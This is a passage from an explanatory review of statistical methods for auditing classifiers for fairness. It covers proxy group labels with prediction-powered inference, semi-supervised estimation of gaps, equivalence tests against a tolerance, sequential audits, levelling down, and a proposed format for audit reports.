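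| Audit set, guessed gender | 56 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 6 points |
| Pool, guessed gender | 28.5% | 21.5% | 7 points |

The estimated gap is 7 + (10 − 6), or 11 points. If the proxy mislabels 10% of the audit set, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 8.4 points for the audit set alone. The proxy's bias cancels out because it affects the pool and the audit set equally.

This plain version can be worse than ignoring the pool. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply both proxy gaps by a number λ (lambda):

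estimated gap = λ × proxy gap in the pool + (true gap in the audit set − λ × proxy gap in the audit set)

A λ of 0 ignores the proxy and a λ of 1 gives the plain version. The best value here is about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 10.8 points with a margin of 5.2. The meaning of λ varies between papers, so anyone copying a formula should check how it defines λ. For example, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the plain version to language models' predictions of survey answers, describes a λ of 0 as relying on the predictions alone.

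### How much the correction saves

The saving depends on how closely the proxy-based calculation follows the true one for individual people. Each person contributes to the measured gap according to their group and whether the model was right, and the proxy gives each person a second, approximate contribution. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with a very large pool and the best λ, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. The audit set is then worth

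1 / (1 − correlation²)

times its size. A correlation of 0.9 makes it worth about five times as much, while 0.5 adds only a third.

The next table converts a proxy's accuracy into these values. The conversion assumes that the model's gap is small, the proxy is equally accurate for both groups, and the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's. The last two columns use the proportion of surgeons who are women in the test data from De-Arteaga and colleagues.

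| Groups guessed correctly | Correlation, equal groups | Audit set worth | Correlation, 14.6% women | Audit set worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.3 times its size | 0.38 | 1.2 times its size |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.8 times | 0.69 | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 times | 0.82 | 3.1 times |

Guessing gender from first names could therefore save many labels in a population where such guesses work well, but guessing race from names would save far fewer. The plain version, which omits λ, gives a less precise estimate than the audit set alone when the correlation is below 0.5.

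Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine-translation datasets, combining a few human quality scores with automatic scores for every translation. They compared translation systems, not demographic groups, but their calculation can also be used to compare gaps before and after debiasing. Each person then contributes the difference between the two models' results, which is zero when both are right or both are wrong.

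The guarantees hold for large samples. In a small audit set, the estimate of λ is noisy and the normal approximation may fail. Gao and colleagues therefore offer a test based on random shuffling, though it requires the data to be symmetric. The audit set and the pool must also come from the same population. If a company asked mainly users with female names for their gender, it would have to weight the audit set before applying the formula.

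The proxy's training data must also exclude the audit set. Otherwise, the proxy would make fewer errors there than in the pool, and the correction would be too small. A company with no other group labels can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains several proxies, each on part of the labelled set, and checks each on the rest. This gave more stable results than splitting the set once.

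Awasthi and colleagues suggest another way to save labels: asking for the true group of the people whose group the proxy is least certain about. On the census data, this needed far fewer labels than asking people at random. However, the random forest proxy's estimate was within a point of the true gap before any correction, so a worse proxy would be a harder test. People chosen this way are also not a random sample, so the auditor cannot simply use them for prediction-powered inference.

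### Group labels from language models

Wang and colleagues suggest using language models to infer missing group labels, but warn that such methods may amplify existing biases. This takes little effort, since one prompt can replace a specially trained proxy, but the model usually reads the same text as the classifier being audited.

Language models may also guess an author's demographics when the text contains no evidence of them. *DAIQ* (2025) tests this by having models infer and justify the attributes of a question's author when the question gives no explicit clue to them. Any attribute a model names must therefore come from an association with the topic or wording. In an audit, such guesses would sort texts by stereotype. Asking the model for its confidence may not help identify them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged authors'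 ages with poorly calibrated confidence, and that asking them to explain their answers did not correct the errors. The study used only three texts, chosen to go against stereotype, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

A fixed rule is easier to check. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) labels the gender of machine-written biographies by counting words such as "he" and "she", and leaves ties unlabelled.

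None of these studies corrects a language model's guesses with people's own answers to audit a text classifier. Prediction-powered inference would allow this, and it would remove the bias even if the guesses followed stereotypes, though such guesses would save fewer labels. Guessing people's groups also creates risks. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a tool built for an internal audit may later find wider use, and Shao and colleagues make a similar point about profiling users.

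### When the task labels are missing

A company may know its users' groups but have no task labels. For example, it may have thousands of comments from people who have stated their gender, but nobody has labelled the comments as toxic or harmless. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses the model's own confidence to fill in the missing labels. A *calibrated* model is right on 80% of the texts to which it gives 80% confidence, so its accuracy can be estimated without task labels. Most models are not calibrated, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between groups.

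Their method first uses the labelled examples to learn a curve for each group that converts the model's confidence into a realistic probability. It then applies the curves to the unlabelled examples and calculates the gap. The method is *Bayesian*, meaning it starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible curves, and updates it with the data. The result is a range of plausible gaps.

Ji and colleagues tested four types of model on six tabular datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. When they estimated a neural network's accuracy gap between men and women in the census data, the average error was 19.7 points with ten labelled examples alone. Adding about 10,000 unlabelled examples reduced it to 5.1 points. For the TPR gap, the error fell from 16.3 to 4.3 points with 200 labelled examples.

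These gains are less impressive than they look, because always estimating a gap of zero would also have beaten the labelled data in many cases. Ji and colleagues note that the true gaps in false positive rate were often below 10 points, while estimates from few labels were off by 10 or 20. The method sometimes did worse than the labelled data alone. For a neural network's gap in true positive rate between men and women in German credit data, the error rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. In that case, the 200 labels already covered most of the 334 test records.

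The method also fails if its curves have the wrong shape. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) simulated a case in which the model's scores behaved differently across groups and across a second characteristic. With 400 labelled examples, the method substantially underestimated the TPR gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value.

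Gao and Gronsbell's method, *Infairness*, fits a flexible regression for each group to predict missing task labels from the model's score and other facts, such as age or insurance type. Because the regression also includes the model's final decision as an input, its errors in the labelled data average almost exactly zero both among the people the model accepted and among those it rejected. This protects the estimated gap even when individual predictions are poor, much as the correction on the audit set does in prediction-powered inference.

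They applied the method to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, one of the few tests on text. Doctors had labelled 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no labels. Compared with using the labelled data alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated TPR gap between white and other patients by at least 43.5%, so the 872 labels gave about the same precision as 1,540 would have given alone. Even so, the audit found no statistically significant gap.

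Infairness requires the labelled examples to be a random sample, either overall or within each group. It currently compares only two groups. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its intervals missed the true gap too often, though it did no worse than using the labelled data alone.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Ji and colleagues' method assumes that the groups' curves come from a common distribution, so a group with few labels gets a curve close to those of the other groups. Statisticians call this *borrowing strength*, and it can also help an auditor who has no unlabelled text.

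Suppose the true gaps in 28 occupations average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In an audit set of 1,000 biographies, the standard error of each occupation's gap is about 13.4 points. If the measured gap for surgeons is 25 points, much of it is probably noise. The usual formula multiplies it by

true variance / (true variance + squared standard error) = 100 / (100 + 180) = 0.36

and gives an estimate of 9 points. Across all the occupations, such estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw gaps. But if surgeons really are an exception, with a true gap of 25 points, the calculation hides most of it. An auditor looking for the worst-served group should therefore report the raw gap and its interval as well.

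### A different test for very small groups

The size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues prevents auditors from treating a handful of examples as conclusive, but it does not reduce the number of labels they need. Suppose the audit set contains four women rappers and the model recognises all four. The usual standard error is √(1 × 0 / 4), or zero, even though four examples are too few to be certain how often the model recognises women rappers in general.

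When the counts are too small for the normal approximation, the test switches to a Bayesian calculation. By default, its prior treats every TPR from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After four successes out of four, the 95% interval for women's TPR runs from 48% to over 99%. The auditor simulates many plausible TPRs for each group, subtracts one group's from the other's, and reports a gap only if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

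Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed 10-point threshold on 20 random train-test splits of data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For one small group, the threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while the test never did.

The choice of prior matters most when the group is smallest. If the model recognised all four women in a sample, the best single estimate of women's TPR under the default prior would be 5/6, or 83%. If it also recognised 900 of 1,000 men, the estimated gap would be 7 points against women. The interval would include zero, but someone who read only the estimate would get the direction of the measured gap wrong. Ferrara and colleagues allow auditors to replace the default prior with one based on earlier results, which would reduce this effect if those results came from a similar model and population.

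## What may be concluded when the audit finds no gap?

An audit can find no significant gap because the model is fair or because the audit set is too small to tell. Suppose a model is right on 88 of 100 women and 88 of 100 men. The measured gap is zero, with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −9 to +9 points. The result is consistent with a perfectly fair model, but also with one that is 8 points more accurate for men.

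A developer who only has to avoid a significant result is therefore more likely to pass with fewer labels. Some published procedures set this standard. The one in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval contains zero. With 100 people per group, such a rule would certify most models that have a 5-point gap.

### Who has to prove what

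An outside critic who accuses a model of bias should have to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, while a developer who claims the model is fair should have to show that the gap is below it. Singh and colleagues' sample-size formula is for the critic's test. They add that internal auditors might prefer to swap the two hypotheses, so that a positive result supports fairness.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) argues that regulators should use the developer's version, because the firm controls the system. It adopts the *equivalence test*, which dates from drug regulation in the 1980s. With a tolerance of 5 points, this test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the data rule out both a gap of +5 points or more and a gap of −5 points or less. The model passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.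 A model whose true gap is 5 points then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The table compares these verdicts with the results of an ordinary significance test, for accuracies around 88%.

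| Examples per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −7.6 to 7.6 | No significant gap | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 1 | −1.4 to 3.4 | No significant gap | Pass |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Significant gap | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 8 | 5.6 to 10.4 | Significant gap | Fail |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Significant gap | Pass |

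The last row shows how an equivalence test can help developers. In a large audit, it can confirm that a gap is small, whereas a significance test flags even trivial gaps.

Huang and Hooker tried the test on prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same driver in different areas. To pass, an insurer's risk-adjusted difference between mostly minority areas and the rest had to stay within $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and within a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. A significance test would also have flagged all 34, so the choice of test made no difference. The choice of tolerance did matter, because USAA Casualty, which charged about 9.5% ($35) more in minority areas, met the ratio limit and failed only the dollar limit.

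### What it costs to show that a gap is small

If the true gap is zero and the model is right 88% of the time, an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point tolerance takes

n per group = 8.56 × 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.05² ≈ 720

The 8.56 is (1.64 + 1.28)². The 1.64 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.28 comes from the 20% risk that a fair model doesn't pass. Chance can push a fair model's result too far in either direction, so each direction is allowed half of that risk. With fewer than about 230 examples per group, the model can't pass even if the measured gap is exactly zero.

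Huang and Hooker's planning formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which would give about 520 examples per group. That is enough for a developer who only has to rule out a gap against one particular group. With that many examples, a perfectly fair model would pass the test for the two-sided claim only about 60% of the time.

The figure of 720 examples is close to the number needed to detect a 5-point gap. Equivalence testing needs many more when debiasing leaves a gap that is acceptable but not zero. The next table keeps the tolerance at 5 points and the average accuracy at 88%.

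| True gap | Examples per group for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 720 |
| 1 point | 850 |
| 2 points | 1,450 |
| 3 points | 3,260 |
| 4 points | 13,000 |

A claim about all 28 occupations in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies would need far more labelled examples. The significance level needs no correction for multiple tests, because the model must pass all 28, including the test for any occupation where its gap is too large. But with 720 women and 720 men in each occupation, a perfectly fair model would pass all 28 tests only 0.2% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,560 people of each gender per occupation, or 87,000 biographies in total. The dataset is too small for this in at least one occupation, since it contains only 1,406 rappers.

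### Early warning and proof of a violation

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of a test against a tolerance. *Violation certification* supports a formal accusation, so it limits false accusations to 5% when the gap equals the tolerance. *Sensitivity screening* gives an early warning and accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive of two screening tests raises an alarm 12.6% of the time at that same gap.

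In one simulation, an audit covered 26 groups of about 38 people each, and half of them exceeded the tolerance. Screening found 58% of the violations and certification found 19%. On average, 15.5% of the groups that screening flagged were false alarms, compared with 4.4% for certification. When every group sat exactly at the tolerance, screening wrongly flagged at least one in 90% of audits.

A simpler screening test would probably work better. Part of the current test compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the gap but triggers an alarm in 5% of audits. According to the paper's formulas, the test has a 74% chance of detecting a gap two standard errors above the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test with the same 12.6% false-alarm rate when the gap equals the tolerance would have an 80% chance.

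Tang and colleagues also audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among defendants it rated high-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, and the certification test gave a lower bound of 2.5 points on the difference, with 90% confidence. This proves a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. Failing to prove a violation at 3 points does not show compliance, because a lower bound does not limit how large the gap may be. To show compliance, a developer needs an upper bound, which the equivalence test provides.

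*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor tests one example at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Clearing a model takes less evidence than declaring a violation. The auditor declares a violation when a gap above the tolerance explains the results 16 times as well as a gap within it, but clears the model when a gap within the tolerance explains them about 5 times as well as a gap above it.

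In tests on models that predict high incomes from census data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the audit needed about 200 examples on average when the share of people predicted to have high incomes differed by 17 points between men and women. But for two models with gaps in true positive rate of 7.5 and 8.2 points, 80% and 70% of the audits ended without a verdict, although up to 3,362 people with high incomes were available. An auditor who plans to collect more data after an inconclusive result should fix the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch increases the chance of a false pass.

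### What a passed audit leaves open

Even a large audit covers only the groups that someone labelled. An audit by gender gives no information about dialect or age, and it can miss a gap between combinations of groups. Suppose a model recognises 90% of younger women and older men but only 70% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people. The model would pass separate audits by gender and by age, despite differences of 20 points between the combined groups. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) notes that researchers had previously evaluated debiasing in NLP on only one attribute at a time.

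A model that passes on one fairness measure can still fail on another. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one income model to predict high incomes equally often for men and women. The two rates differed by only 0.4 points, but the model's TPR gap was 32 points, compared with 7.5 for the same design without the constraint. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) found similar problems with systems that warn schools about struggling students. It tested six adjustments on 42,138 student records, and none brought consistent gains. Some improved the fairness measures on a dashboard while the burdens on students stayed the same or grew.

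A tolerance may also need to change with the population. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) studies a measure that counts comparable pairs of people in which the one from the more protected context gets the worse outcome. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, and their expected share depends on who lives where and whom the auditor compares. A fixed threshold can therefore be strict in one population and lenient in another. The RMS TPR gap has the same weakness, because its typical value for a fair model depends on how many examples the auditor has.

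A finding of no gap applies only to the model version the auditor tested. According to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), a full audit can take months, during which the owner may need to change the model. An earlier proposal required the new version to give the same answers on the audit examples, but this left almost no room for real changes. Ajarra and Basu instead ask the owner which kinds of model it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those with the same gap as the current one. Their main results concern differences in how often a model gives a positive prediction rather than TPR gaps, so a company that relies on the latter should repeat the audit after each update.

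### Gaps that close because everyone does worse

The original surgeon classifier recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons. A new version that recognised 50% of each would have no gap and could pass an equivalence test, although both groups would be worse off. Philosophers and lawyers call this *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that it happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups is often the way to equalise them with the least loss of accuracy.

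*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports this pattern in four prediction tasks based on US census data, such as income and employment. One debiasing method set separate decision thresholds for each group to equalise error rates. It reduced the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination. Part of the loss arose because the method optimised balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. By that measure, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off combination. A basic accuracy check would have caught most cases, because when the method reduced a gap by race or sex, its accuracy was within a point of the ordinary model's only 1.7% of the time.

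Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. After a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery so that ads for opportunities such as housing would reach more balanced audiences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

BLIND and JTT do not force groups to be equal, so they do not create this incentive. They can still make a model worse for everyone, and the gap alone would not show it.

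### Would a second audit recommend the same method?

Tomar also tested how missing group labels affect an audit's recommendation. Each simulated audit compared ordinary training with four debiasing methods and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. The recommendation changed in 53.8% when the whole audit was rerun with all labels and a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

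These percentages are not strictly comparable. Tomar kept the same rows of data when hiding labels, but changing the seed also changed the rows, which added variation. The 53.8% would be lower if the data were held fixed. The study therefore shows that a recommendation can be unstable even when no labels are missing, but not that missing labels matter less than chance. It also does not show what happens when an audit set lacks labels, because Tomar always used complete labels for evaluation.

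With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but much of this was an artefact. Two of the methods do nothing without group labels, so they produced the same model as ordinary training, and the choice among the three was alphabetical. When identical models were counted only once, the figure fell to 43.7%.

### A format for the report

Tomar proposes that audit reports disclose nine things, including every method considered, the rule for choosing among them, the number of people whose group is unknown, and how much results vary between seeds. The report should also identify the worst-off group, which in Tomar's tests differed between two ordinary models 58% of the time when only the seed changed. Tomar has not yet tested the format with regulators or other readers.

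The table applies these ideas to an invented audit of the recruitment company's debiased occupation classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, which the auditor tested once |
| Examples per group and class | 400 female and 400 male surgeons; another 31 surgeons did not state their gender |
| Each group's TPR | Women 85%, men 88% (before debiasing: women 78%, men 90%) |
| Signed gap, men minus women | 3 points, 90% interval −1 to 7 |
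| Smallest gap the set could detect | About 7 points, with 80% power at the 5% level |
| Tolerance, set before the audit | 5 points in either direction |
| Verdict | Insufficient information |
| Variation across seeds | Gaps of 1.5 to 5.8 points in five training runs |
| Not tested | Other occupations, race, age, combinations of groups, non-binary people, precision, later versions |

The rates before and after debiasing show that most of the improvement came from recognising more women, although the model now recognises slightly fewer men. The company can report that the audit found no significant gap, but it can't claim that the gap is below 5 points. If the true gap is 3 points, the company would need about 3,600 surgeons of each gender for an 80% chance of proving that claim.
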